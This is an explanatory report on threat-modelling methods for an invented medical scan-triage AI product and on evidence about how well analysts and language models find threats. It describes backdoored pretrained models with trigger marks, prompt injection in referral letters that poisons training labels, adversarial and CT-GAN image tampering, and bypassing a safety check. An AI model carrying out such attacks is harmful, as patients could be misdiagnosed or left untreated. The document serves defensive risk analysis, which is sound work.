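The standard questions can miss a pretrained model that someone poisoned during training. For outside parties, MITRE and MDIC suggest asking only about spoofing and repudiation, because a manufacturer may not know how those parties work internally. So the team asks whether someone could pose as the supplier and whether someone could alter the model during delivery. The answer to both questions is no if the real supplier delivers the poisoned model unaltered. The team can partly fix this by adding the supplier's training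 data to the diagram, even if it knows almost nothing about that data, and sending the supplier the resulting questions.

The playbook's definition of tampering is too narrow for the retraining pool. It covers only *unauthorised* modification, but customer hospitals have permission to send scans. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which adapts the method for AI, extends tampering to cover statistical contamination of training data, and treats jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) as elevation of privilege. It also adds "probabilistic trust boundaries" to the diagram. In the scan-triage product, one could go between the classifier and the check on drafts, because the check relies on a score that is only probably right.

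These changes help only if someone on the team understands how models are trained. In *SecMLOps* (2026), which applies STRIDE to a pedestrian-detection system, a security engineer ran the sessions, an architect mapped the data flows, and a data scientist identified weaknesses in the model pipeline. The analysis covers altered images in training and in operation. A device maker that followed ISO's examples of team members might not include a data scientist.

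Retraining is hard to show in any diagram of parts. The classifier released in April occupies the same box as the one released in January, so the team sees no reason in the diagram to reopen its analysis, even if the new version has learned to respond to a trigger mark.

### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from something an attacker wants and works back to the ways of achieving it. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the goal at the top and divides it into smaller goals. Under an OR node, any one of these is enough. Under an AND node, the attacker needs all of them. Here is part of a tree for the scan-triage product, with the goal of delaying treatment for a patient's bleed:

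- The classifier scores the scan as routine (OR)
  - An intruder gets onto the hospital network AND finds an alteration that works
  - The classifier contains a hidden trigger AND someone adds the mark to the scan
- The scan never reaches the radiologist's list (OR)
  - Someone with an administrator password removes it
  - A malformed scan crashes the software first
- Many other scans also look urgent
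  - An intruder alters routine scans so that the classifier flags them
- The radiologist signs a report that omits the bleed (AND)
  - The draft omits it
  - The check doesn't block the draft
  - The radiologist misses it on the images

A team using STRIDE goes through the product part by part, so it could easily miss the third branch and record only the attack that lowers a score. In the third branch, nobody tampers with the scan that shows the bleed, and the classifier correctly marks it as urgent. But if an intruder has made 30 routine scans look urgent too, the patient may still wait for hours.

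The last branch contains the attack missing from the catalogues. One altered scan can meet the first two conditions, and an analyst looking for a way to meet both has a good chance of noticing this.

Schneier also suggests estimating what each step would cost the attacker. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest option, and an AND node takes the sum of its steps. Suppose an attack must satisfy two conditions, and the cheapest way to satisfy each is to alter a scan for $20,000. The tree puts the attack at $40,000, although one altered scan satisfies both conditions and the attacker pays only once. A manufacturer that ignored attacks costing more than $30,000 would wrongly drop this one. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards that one attacker can disable together is the same mistake.

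MITRE and MDIC, like FDA, advise against putting probabilities on attackers' actions. Rough estimates of what each attack would cost the attacker are still useful for comparison. Schneier's attack tree for PGP, an email encryption program, shows that recording what someone types would be much easier than breaking the encryption, although people worried about the length of the key. Similarly, removing a scan with a stolen password would probably cost an attacker less than finding a subtle change that fools the classifier.

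An attack tree depends less on the diagram than STRIDE does, but more on which attacker goals the manufacturer chooses to analyse. Asking how else someone could get in might remind an analyst of the remote-support tool, even if it is missing from the diagram. But a manufacturer that draws trees only for missed bleeds won't find membership inference, because that attack doesn't cause them.

Building an attack tree also depends heavily on expertise. Schneier admits that an analyst may forget an attack, and recommends passing the tree to someone else and repeating the process, possibly over several months. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, suggests asking at each node whether it could happen another way, and using STRIDE or a literature review to look for gaps. MITRE and MDIC suggest checking that at least one path crosses every trust boundary. They recommend a more structured method, such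 as STRIDE, for a team's first attempt.

With AI, the branches of an attack tree can end before they are detailed enough to be informative. A step such as "finds an alteration that works" might take an afternoon with published software or six months of research, and the team may have to attack its own classifier to find out which. "The pretrained model contains a hidden trigger" is even harder to break down if the supplier won't say how it trained the model. Retraining the classifier can change the answers, so an estimate such as "$20,000" needs the classifier's version number next to it.

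### Unsafe decisions and STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. In the scan-triage product, the classifier controls the order of the list, and the radiologist controls the report that the ward relies on. The team then looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are decisions or commands that could lead to a hazard in some circumstances, and asks what could cause each one. The security version, STPA-Sec, includes attackers among the causes.

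*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations to consider for every control action. Here they are for three actions in the scan-triage product:

| Control action | Missing | Wrong | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier moves a scan up the list | A scan with a bleed stays at the bottom | Routine scans fill the top | The scan moves up after the evening shift has left | The scan drops back when the software restarts |
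| The check releases a draft | The ward waits for a correct report | The draft omits a bleed | The check releases the draft before the classifier has scored the scan | Doesn't apply |
| The radiologist works down the list | The radiologist waits for phone calls instead | An intruder has reordered the list | The radiologist reads the draft first and the images afterwards | The shift ends with a bleed still on the list |

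The early release of a draft shows what STPA can add. Suppose the software releases a draft when no urgency score has arrived, because the developers didn't want a slow classifier to hold up reports. An attacker can then bypass the check by slowing the classifier down, without altering its score. Both programs might pass their own tests, and the data-flow diagram would look normal.

An analyst using STPA also considers what the radiologist believes about the check. After three months without a wrong draft, a radiologist may assume that the check catches every omission and spend less time on scans with reassuring drafts. But the check relies on the classifier, so when the classifier misses a bleed, the check can't catch the omission, and the radiologist may be looking at that scan less carefully.

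*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, including a Dutch project to warn clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. They point out that such a tool nominally supports a clinician's decision but effectively becomes a controller if the hospital requires clinicians to use it. Similarly, if a hospital tells radiologists to read scans strictly in the order set by the scan-triage classifier, the classifier determines how long each patient waits. The manufacturer might not know about that rule, so its control diagram could be wrong for some customers.

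The diagram can also include patients and other staff. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses STPA to examine unsafe actions by radiographers and patients during robot-assisted breast screening. For head scans, the team could ask what happens if a radiographer attaches the wrong patient's letter.

AI products need diagrams of the development process as well as the finished product. Rismani and colleagues made nine control diagrams for their three systems, covering activities such as data collection, model development and use. A common problem was that developers used another team's data with no channel for feedback between the two teams. In the scan-triage product, radiologists may not know that their signed reports become training data. A radiologist who habitually writes "no acute bleed" for an old bleed would unintentionally introduce errors into the next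 classifier.

Rismani and colleagues also added a class of scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. They argue that ordinary STPA doesn't typically cover these because it assumes a system's capabilities are fixed. For example, a retrained classifier might produce scores in a different range while the check on those scores still uses its old threshold.

A team using STPA finds unsafe decisions more reliably than the attacks behind them. It will probably record "the classifier scores a bleed as routine because its training data was wrong", but it will still need someone who knows about trigger marks to work out how an attacker could cause this.

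### A grid of assets, stages and attacks

Foundjem and colleagues organise threats to machine learning by the assets at risk, the stage of the system's life and its layers, such as data, models and infrastructure. A manufacturer can turn a similar arrangement into a grid. For the scan-triage product, it could use:

- Eight assets: the pretrained model, the training data, the classifier, the language model, incoming scans, incoming text, the scores and drafts, and the cloud service.
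- Six stages: purchase, training, testing and release, installation, clinical use, and retirement.
- Six attack classes: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, model extraction, membership inference and prompt injection. Supply-chain compromise doesn't need its own class because the purchase stage covers most of it.

That makes 8 × 6 × 6 = 288 cells. Each asks whether one kind of attack could affect one asset at one stage. Many cells make no sense, and the team can remove them in groups as long as it records why:

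| Reason for removal | Cells removed | What would make the reason untrue |
|---|---|---|
| No language model reads the pretrained model, training data, classifier, incoming scans or cloud service, so prompt injection can't affect them | 30 | A language model gains access to one of them |
| Incoming scans, incoming text, and scores and drafts don't exist before installation | 51 more | A hospital tries the product before release |
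| Evasion needs a model in use, so it doesn't apply at purchase, training or retirement | 18 more | A hospital keeps using a retired version |

The team now has 189 cells to consider, which would take about nine and a half hours at three minutes each. Many cells will cover the same attack at neighbouring stages and can share one entry in the risk file.

Then a data engineer reads the first reason and objects. Before each retraining, a small program uses another language model to read the signed reports and label each scan "bleed" or "no bleed". Nobody put this program on the data-flow diagram, because it runs at the manufacturer and isn't part of what hospitals buy. An instruction hidden in a referral letter could end up in a draft, survive into the signed report and change the label on a training scan, so that prompt injection poisons the classifier. The team puts six cells back, so 195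 remain.

The engineer could correct the mistake only because the team had written down its reason. Shostack similarly recommends that analysts mark a branch of an attack tree as impossible instead of deleting it, so that others can see they considered it.

The grid is good at finding familiar attacks in unfamiliar places, but it often misses attacks that combine several cells. With these six classes, it also leaves out stolen passwords and other conventional attacks. It depends on a complete list of assets.

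For opaque models, the team needs to be able to answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". If most of the pretrained model's cells are marked "unknown", the team has a reason to question the supplier or test the model more thoroughly. Retraining is easier to handle with this method than with the others, because the team can reopen just the training stage every three months. That stage has 22 cells after the pruning and the engineer's correction.

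### Comparing what the methods find

Here is what a competent team would probably find with each method. These are judgements about an invented product, not test results.

| Threat | STRIDE | Attack tree | STPA | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell which hospital sent a poisoned scan | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| False urgent flags bury a real one | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
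| One altered scan fools the classifier and disables the check | Unlikely | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely |
| The check releases a draft before the score arrives | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes | No |
| A hidden instruction changes a training label | Only if the labelling program is on the diagram | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes |
| The real supplier delivers a poisoned model | Unlikely | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
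| Queries reveal who was in the training data | Yes | Only with privacy as a goal | Only with privacy as a loss | Yes |
| An intruder uses a stolen administrator password | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |

STRIDE and the grid can share a list of parts, so using both takes less work than doing each separately. But neither is much help with combinations or timing. A small manufacturer with time for two methods might do better with STRIDE and STPA, then add attack trees for its two or three worst hazards. It would need to include the training process in both diagrams, or it could still miss the labelling program.

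### Published applications

Most of the published applications here come from people who designed or adapted the method. Such a case study can show that the method is usable on a real product, how long it takes, and that it finds particular threats, which readers can check. It usually can't show how many threats the method missed, because measuring that requires experiments with a reference list of threats. It also can't show that another team would get the same results, because the designers know their method unusually well and often choose the products.

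The playbook provides even less evidence of this kind because its three devices are fictional. MITRE and MDIC developed it from training sessions and interviews with manufacturers, and say they don't intend it to be prescriptive. It gives good advice on how to do the analysis, but it doesn't measure how well that advice works.

In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) studied recalls and adverse events involving real devices. They also built tools to find ways of feeding false data to a medical model in use. The analyst adapts a template control diagram, then answers questionnaires about the connected equipment and its technology. The tools search a public database for known vulnerabilities in that technology and look for published attacks on similar models. A language model then writes the steps an attacker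 might take.

In an earlier manual analysis of 15 devices, the group judged 11 to be open to false data injection. One was IDx-DR, which checks retinal images for diabetic eye disease. Its camera came with a computer running Windows 7, which had known vulnerabilities, so an attacker might be able to alter the images without breaking into IDx-DR itself. A manufacturer whose diagram covered only its own software would miss this threat.

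The figure of 11 in 15 reflects what looked possible from device descriptions, published attacks and vulnerability records. The group marked the learning algorithm as a best guess for eight of the 15 devices. A manufacturer would know more about its own model, though perhaps not about a pretrained one.

One of the tools, MedAIScout, searches for published attacks on a device's type of model. It found relevant attacks for four of the five devices Mitra and colleagues tried. The tools also produced a nine-step attack on d-Nav, which recommends insulin doses. The attacker breaks into a patient's Wi-Fi router, alters the glucose readings on their way to the cloud, and causes an overdose. This example assumes the patient's router has a particular unpatched flaw.

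In a follow-up, the same group (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *SAMD*) automated more of the process and tried it on five FDA-cleared devices, including ABMD, which measures bone density from CT scans. The tool retrieved 165 vulnerability records and selected 57 as useful for injecting false data. The researchers checked the 57 by hand and agreed with 36, a precision of 63%.

They know much less about recall. They checked a random sample of 22 of the 108 rejected records and found none that were relevant. But if 12 of the 108 had been relevant, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in the sample, and the tool would have found only 36 of 48 relevant records, or 75%. The tool also retrieved at most the ten most recent records for each technology, so neither figure includes older vulnerabilities that it did not retrieve.

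Hallajiyan and colleagues report that the attack scenarios were 95.3% accurate, but this is an average across devices, so the single scenario for an embryo-assessment program counts as much as all 17 for IDx-DR. Counting scenarios equally gives 32 correct out of 36, or 89%. Language models judged the scenarios by checking whether each step was consistent with the device and the vulnerability, and nobody carried out the attacks.

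The tool is still attractive for its speed, taking about three minutes on IDx-DR compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. At that speed, the scan-triage manufacturer could repeat the search every week and have a person review the results, as Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend. But both studies deal only with false data that reaches a model in use, so the manufacturer would need another method for its retraining pool.

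Spyderisk, a general security tool from the University of Southampton, has a knowledge base of threat patterns. The user draws the system, and the software looks for arrangements of parts that match a pattern, then follows the consequences from one part to the next. *Knowledge Modelling for Automated Risk Assessment of Cybersecurity and Indirect Patient Harms* (Senior, Carmichael and colleagues) extends these chains to six outcomes that can harm patients: absent, delayed or wrong diagnosis, and absent, delayed or inappropriate treatment. This helps when passing results from the security analysis to the safety file.

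The main example is a phone app that recommends insulin doses from glucose readings and photographs of food. Spyderisk traced a high risk of inappropriate treatment back to a fake glucose sensor that could pair with the phone in a public place. Secure pairing reduced the risk to medium. Another control made the patient wait for up-to-date instructions, which prevented treatment based on old data but created a risk of delayed treatment. Spyderisk shows this trade-off and leaves the decision to its user.

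Senior and colleagues limited the workflow to non-emergency care in which a person reviews the results before acting. Suspected bleeding in the brain is an emergency, so the scan-triage manufacturer would have to revise the assumptions about acceptable delay. It would also have to check how the model represents AI. In the insulin example, Senior and colleagues combined the glucose readings and food photographs into one data asset and say this gives the same results. That may be true for a spoofed sensor, but an altered photograph can mislead an image model even when every glucose reading is genuine. For the same reason, the scan-triage manufacturer would need to treat its scans and referral letters as separate data assets.

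## Experiments on how many threats analysts, experts and language models find

To measure how many threats an analyst misses, researchers compare the analyst's list with a reference list, which is the set of threats they accept as the right answer for that system. They calculate recall, the share of the reference list that the analyst found, and precision, the share of the analyst's reported threats that were real. Most of these experiments have involved students using STRIDE.

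### Students using STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen asked small teams of final-year master's students in computer science, 57 students in all, to analyse a system that newspapers use to publish digital editions. The students had lectures on the method, about 50 pages of documentation, and a set of "threat trees" that break STRIDE's six kinds of threat down into specific attacks. The researchers decided which of those attacks applied to the system, and counted an attack as missed if a team gave no example of it.

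In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) gave 110 master's students a home monitoring system with sensors, a gateway and a cloud service to analyze for threats. Some teams went through their diagram one part at a time, and the others one interaction at a time. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated this with 45 students, nearly all in pairs, but didn't measure recall.

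| Experiment | Teams | Reference list | Recall | Precision | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | Attacks in the threat trees that applied | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.8 (per person) |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year, with some security controls added | 4 | Same | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.5 (per person) |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by part | 14 | A separate list for each team's diagram | 0.62 | 0.60 | 4.35 (per team) |
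| Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction | 13 | Same | 0.49 | 0.60 | 3.27 (per team) |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by part | 12 | One list, merged from the earlier experiment | Not measured | 0.40 | 2.5 (per team) |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction | 10 | Same | Not measured | 0.43 | 3.57 (per team) |

In the first experiment, the reference list of attacks came from the same threat trees that the students were using, so they had the answers in front of them. They still found only 36% of the attacks on average in the first two years. The best team found 53 attacks and missed 2, while another team found 8 and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall was 29%.

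Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of possible attacks overwhelmed the teams. The trees had 20 entries for denial of service alone. At the students' pace, checking every attack against every part would have taken one analyst up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest. But the number of correct threats wasn't related to the hours a team spent, so more time might not have helped much.

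The students also didn't seem to realise how many threats they had missed. Teams that rated the search as more difficult tended to find more. If an analyst at the scan-triage manufacturer finds the work easy and finishes with confidence, that is probably weak evidence that they found most of the threats.

Recall was higher in the second experiment, but there each team drew its own diagram and the researchers wrote a separate reference list to match it. A team that left something out of its diagram probably had fewer threats to find, which could improve its score. This may partly explain why the teams that worked part by part, which tended to draw smaller diagrams, had better recall. Under this scoring, an analyst who left the program that labels scans out of the diagram for the scan-triage product would not lose points for missing the attack on it.

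Students in all three experiments found relatively few threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege. For the scan-triage product, a poisoned batch of scans that nobody can trace to a hospital is a repudiation threat, and a referral letter whose text the language model follows as instructions is an elevation of privilege threat. A manufacturer that uses STRIDE could reasonably spend extra time on these two categories.

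### Professionals, and systems that contain AI

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares a team of automotive professionals using STRIDE with another using eSTRIDE, a variant that adds an analysis of valuable assets and follows whole scenarios. The researchers judged none of the recorded threats incorrect, which looks much better than the students' results, but 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 entries were too vague to judge. For example, the team agreed that someone could hack a phone but didn't discuss how.

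The researchers excluded those 15 entries when they calculated precision. Counting them as wrong would have reduced the STRIDE team's precision from 100% to 44%, about the same as in Mbaka and Tuma's replication, where a threat without a description counted as wrong. One pair of students in that replication submitted 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong by these rules. So the apparent gap between students and professionals could largely reflect a difference in scoring.

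The two professional teams found similar numbers of correct threats, 12 and 13, but the team using eSTRIDE found 8 high-priority ones and the team using STRIDE found only 4. *Finding security threats that matter* reports the same advantage for eSTRIDE across two automotive companies. It also reports that security expertise had a small effect on the quality of the results, but the study observed only 15 people, so the real effect could be much larger, or there might be none.

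There is less evidence for systems that contain AI. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat modelling methods designed for such systems to software that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses language models to write market reports. This software is fairly close to the report-drafting half of the scan-triage product. They compared the results with OWASP's top ten for language models. The methods found different threats and gave limited help with software supply chains and with security problems that involve people. A manufacturer that relied on them might overlook the risk that a pretrained model has been poisoned or that a radiologist will trust a reassuring draft.

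Seven of the software company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They didn't search for threats themselves, so the study can't show how many they would have found.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds on a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant that uses a language model. The researchers sorted the threats into attacks on ordinary infrastructure, attacks on the model, and manipulated conversations. This case study doesn't provide a recall figure for people analysing medical AI, so a device maker has to extrapolate from studies of newspaper publishing and home monitoring.

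### When the reference list is incomplete

All these recall figures are measured against reference lists written by people who may have missed threats too. Suppose the scan-triage product has 60 real threats and the experts' list contains 40 of them. A team reports 40 threats, of which 30 are on the list, 6 are real but not on it, and 4 are wrong. The researchers would calculate both recall and precision as 30 in 40, or 75%. In fact, the team found 36 of the 60 real threats, a recall of 60%, and 36 of its 40 reports were right, a precision of 90%.

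An incomplete list therefore makes a team look less accurate than it is. It also makes the team look more thorough than it is if the missing threats are harder to find than the listed ones, which seems likely. Scandariato and colleagues accepted a threat as correct only if they could relate it to an entry in the threat trees, so a team could have lost marks for finding a real threat that the trees didn't cover.

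*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* compares the output of language models with a list of 745 known threats to 24 systems. The models produced some plausible threats that weren't on the list.

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) took their reference list from two applications that other developers had deliberately built with security flaws for training and testing. They checked whether each tool's threats covered the known flaws. These flaws certainly exist, but a person still has to decide whether a threat matches one, and flaws planted for teaching may be easier to find than accidental ones. The applications could also contain flaws that their developers didn't intend.

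### Expert review

A manufacturer has no reference list for its own product, so it usually asks experts to look for what is missing. They need to know different things:

- A radiologist knows whether colleagues read the draft before the images on a busy night.
- An engineer who trains models knows that a small mark on a few scans can act as a trigger.
- A security tester will probably try a stolen password before trying subtle image noise.
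- A regulatory specialist can point out that membership inference belongs in a European file even though no patient receives the wrong treatment.
- A hospital network engineer may be the only one who has heard of the remote-support tool on the server.

None of the threat-modelling experiments compared a mixed group like this with a group of security analysts. The argument for a mixed group is that people can't report threats that depend on facts they don't know. Professional experience alone isn't enough, since the hospital teams in the antibiotics study overlooked omitted doses.

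The reviewers should write their own lists of threats before they meet. In experiments since the 1950s, people working alone have usually produced more ideas in total, after duplicates are removed, than the same number of people brainstorming together. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) traced much of the difference to turn-taking, because people can't develop or voice their own ideas while someone else is talking. These experiments mostly used everyday problems, so the size of the effect for security threats is uncertain.

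The STRIDE experiments differed too much in tasks and scoring to isolate the effect of team size. Dividing the hourly rates by team size gives about 0.8 to 1.1 correct threats per person per hour for Tuma and Scandariato's teams of four, and 1.3 to 1.8 for the pairs in the replication. That comparison seems to favour small teams, but Scandariato and colleagues' teams of about four also found 1.8.

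Writing lists independently also keeps people from anchoring on the first list they see. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them how often each would be the cause. Some people saw a version with several main branches removed. They should have added the missing branches' share to the category for all other problems, but they mostly divided it among the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

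Reviewers who are asked to comment on the scan-triage manufacturer's draft file will probably improve its existing entries and add few new ones. The manufacturer would do better to send them a description of the product first, collect each reviewer's list of threats, and only then send the file. The description should be accurate, but adding more diagrams may not help. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students to separate real threats from fabricated ones. Adding a data-flow diagram made no significant difference for students who already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of events, although they considered the extra diagram useful.

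After collecting the lists, the manufacturer could use the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. The experts answer questions separately, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons. The experts then revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with a senior radiologist.

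Delphi suits questions such as how severe a missed bleed is or how easily someone could alter a scan. It is riskier for deciding which threats stay in the file, because it tends to move reviewers toward agreement, and a good search depends on them noticing different things. Suppose five reviewers name 31 different threats, 17 of them named by only one person. A facilitator who keeps only threats with at least two supporters would delete more than half the list, perhaps including an attack on the labelling program that only the data engineer knew about. The group should instead respond in writing to each of the 17 and remove one only if it explains why the threat wouldn't work.

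### Language models that generate threats

Adamov and colleagues report the highest recall for a language model. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify threats from a diagram and description of the system. They compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram using STRIDE and a fixed library. The two test applications had 70 known flaws in total. ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 (93%), and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). One application, a fictional bank, had an AI customer-support feature with 10 known flaws. The best ThreMoLIA configurations found all of them, while Microsoft's tool found none.

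This is a strong result for covering known kinds of flaw, but it is weaker evidence of how much work the tool creates, because Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives. ThreMoLIA uses a language model to remove invented threats, and the researchers treated the remaining ones as valid even if they matched no known flaw. A tool that produced 100 threats could therefore get the same score as one that produced 1,000, although somebody at the scan-triage manufacturer would have to read them all. The 93% also uses whichever configuration did best on each application.

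*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) reported much less encouraging results. For two systems that use biometric login, it compared 56 threat models generated by six tools with threat lists written by novices and experts. The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, particularly at producing the threats that experts had identified.

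The two studies may be compatible because known flaws in a training application are usually well-documented types, while an expert's list can include threats that depend on how one product works. Mollaeefar and colleagues also used software to match threats by text similarity, and the software may have missed some matches with different wording. They found that how people prompted the models mattered about as much as the models' reasoning ability.

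Models newer than any named in these studies are now available. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tests OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, and reports that their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work. Current models might do considerably better, so these results aren't a good reason for a manufacturer to reject them. A manufacturer could test a current model with little effort by giving it the description of an older product and checking whether it finds the threats that the company learned about later.

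Other evaluations measured how useful or detailed the output was. In *Auspex* (2025), security experts agreed that an AI assistant produced clear threat scenarios, and mostly agreed that it improved their work. But an expert can find a list clear and helpful without knowing what is missing. In *AegisShield* (2025), the generated threats had a median length of 13 words, compared with 21 for threats that researchers had written in published case studies. Length is a crude measure of detail, but 13 words are rarely enough to explain who the attacker is, how they get in and how a patient is harmed.

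### When people accept wrong suggestions

Asking a model to check threats is a separate task from asking it to find them. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, ran a pilot experiment in which 41 master's students judged 10 real threats and 10 bogus ones. One bogus threat had an attacker without any privileges submitting code to a repository whose protection rules would have blocked it. Some students could ask GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. These are the averages for the four groups:

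| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Data-flow diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Language model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The model mainly made students more willing to accept threats, whether real or bogus. Students with the model alone accepted 2.0 more real threats than students without help, but also 1.6 more bogus ones. Students with both kinds of help accepted real and bogus threats at almost the same rate. Every student who used the model followed its first advice. Most students were new to security or had only attended some lectures, and the groups were small, so experienced reviewers with a current model could behave quite differently.

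Accepting some bogus threats to avoid rejecting real ones might be worthwhile when a team is building its first list, because a bogus threat only wastes some time while a missed one can leave a patient unprotected. This trade is more dangerous when the team asks the model whether the list is finished. Shostack + Friends, a blog on threat modelling, criticises one AI-generated example as "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". Small manufacturers without a security specialist are the most likely to need a model's help, and they are also the least able to notice what it leaves out.

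### Does a model add independent coverage?

Language models have probably been trained on most public threat catalogues, and ThreMoLIA also retrieves material from several of them, including MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's lists. If the scan-triage team prepares its list from ATLAS and a model then suggests the same threats, the agreement is weak evidence that the list is complete, as was the agreement between two teams trained on one catalogue.

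The catalogues also influence some of the tests. *ACSE-Eval* (2025) provides 100 cloud systems with threat models that experts aligned with STRIDE, OWASP's top ten and MITRE's ATT&CK. A model that has learned those sources well has an advantage on such a test, but that advantage may not carry over to threats the sources omit. Adamov and colleagues worried that GPT-5's training data might include their test applications, so they renamed the applications, although a model might still recognise the design.

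A model can still be useful if it isn't independent. The students in Scandariato and colleagues' study missed most of the attacks in trees they had in front of them. A model can go through all 404 combinations of ATLAS techniques and scan-triage parts, and a person can check its answers. This would help the file cover everything on a given list.

To find threats outside the catalogues, the manufacturer needs to give the model information that isn't in them, such as how signed reports become training labels or what the software does when no urgency score arrives. The model might then identify that an attacker can get a draft released by slowing the classifier down. Without the rule for missing scores, the model's answer would only be a guess, as would an outside expert's.

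### Combining reviewers

The experiments give some support for merging independent lists. In the two categories with the most omissions, Scandariato and colleagues found no attacks that all the teams tended to forget, which suggests that different teams missed different things. If each team found 36% of the attacks and their omissions were unrelated, two teams together would find 59% and three would find 74%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some attacks are harder for everyone to find. The calculation also covers only attacks in the threat trees. But since extra hours had no clear benefit, adding a second team seems better than giving the first one twice as long.

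Running the same model again helps less. On the fictional bank, one ThreMoLIA configuration found 54 of the 63 known flaws, and another, which received more documentation, found 52. Together they found 58, so 48 flaws were in both sets. If their omissions had been unrelated, they would have had one or two in common, but they had five. The capture-recapture formula would have estimated a total of 54 × 52 / 48, or 58.5, which suggests that less than one flaw was missing when five were.

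Different models may share fewer mistakes. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) covers a related task, finding signs of an attack in records of computer activity. In one comparison, only 1 of 37 false positives came from more than one model, and the researchers suggest combining models to reduce false positives. For a risk file, requiring two models to agree would also remove any real threat that only one of them found, so it would be safer to use agreement to decide which threats to check first. The result doesn't show whether different models miss the same attacks, because the researchers found missed attacks difficult to study.

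For the scan-triage product, it would be sensible for the radiologist, model trainer, security tester and network engineer to each spend half a day alone listing threats, while a colleague uses a language model to list threats from the catalogues. The four would see the model's list only after handing in their own, and someone who knows the product would check every suggestion before it goes into the file.

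The manufacturer should record who found each threat before merging the lists. This record can help it decide whom to invite to the next review, for example if the network engineer contributed six threats that nobody else had and a second security tester contributed none.

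## Laboratory attacks on medical AI and when the lists caught up

An expert reviewer can only predict that an attack would work. Researchers have tried many attacks on medical AI, mostly in laboratories, and a manufacturer can compare its risk file with their results. If an attack succeeded on a similar system and the file doesn't mention it, the manufacturer has either missed a risk or failed to explain why the attack doesn't apply.

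### Altered images

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers, which looked for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. Like the scan-triage classifier, each started as a pretrained image model and had further training on medical images. The researchers then added disturbances too faint for a person to notice and measured how often the classifiers were still right:

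| Attacker's access | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Full access to the classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only a separately trained model of the same design | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

Finlayson and colleagues also tried a visible patch, a pattern that works on any image, so someone could fix it to a camera lens in advance. Patches developed on the separately trained models reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks. The team didn't test any defences, but suggested that imaging equipment could store a digital fingerprint of each image, which would reveal later changes but not a patch on the lens.

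A year later, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) found that medical classifiers can be easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs, but that simple detectors could recognise the altered images. The detectors scored over 98% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A detector with that score could still flag 5% of normal scans, which would mean two false alarms a day in a hospital that does 40 scans daily. An attacker who knew about the detector could also look for changes it misses.

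In these experiments, a radiologist who opened the altered image would still see the disease. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, showed how to fool the radiologist as well. Their software redraws a small block of a CT scan to add or remove a lung tumour. Three radiologists read 70 tampered scans and 30 genuine ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with an added tumour, and judged the patient healthy in 94% of the cases with a tumour removed. Even after learning of the attack, they misjudged 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals. A lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with.

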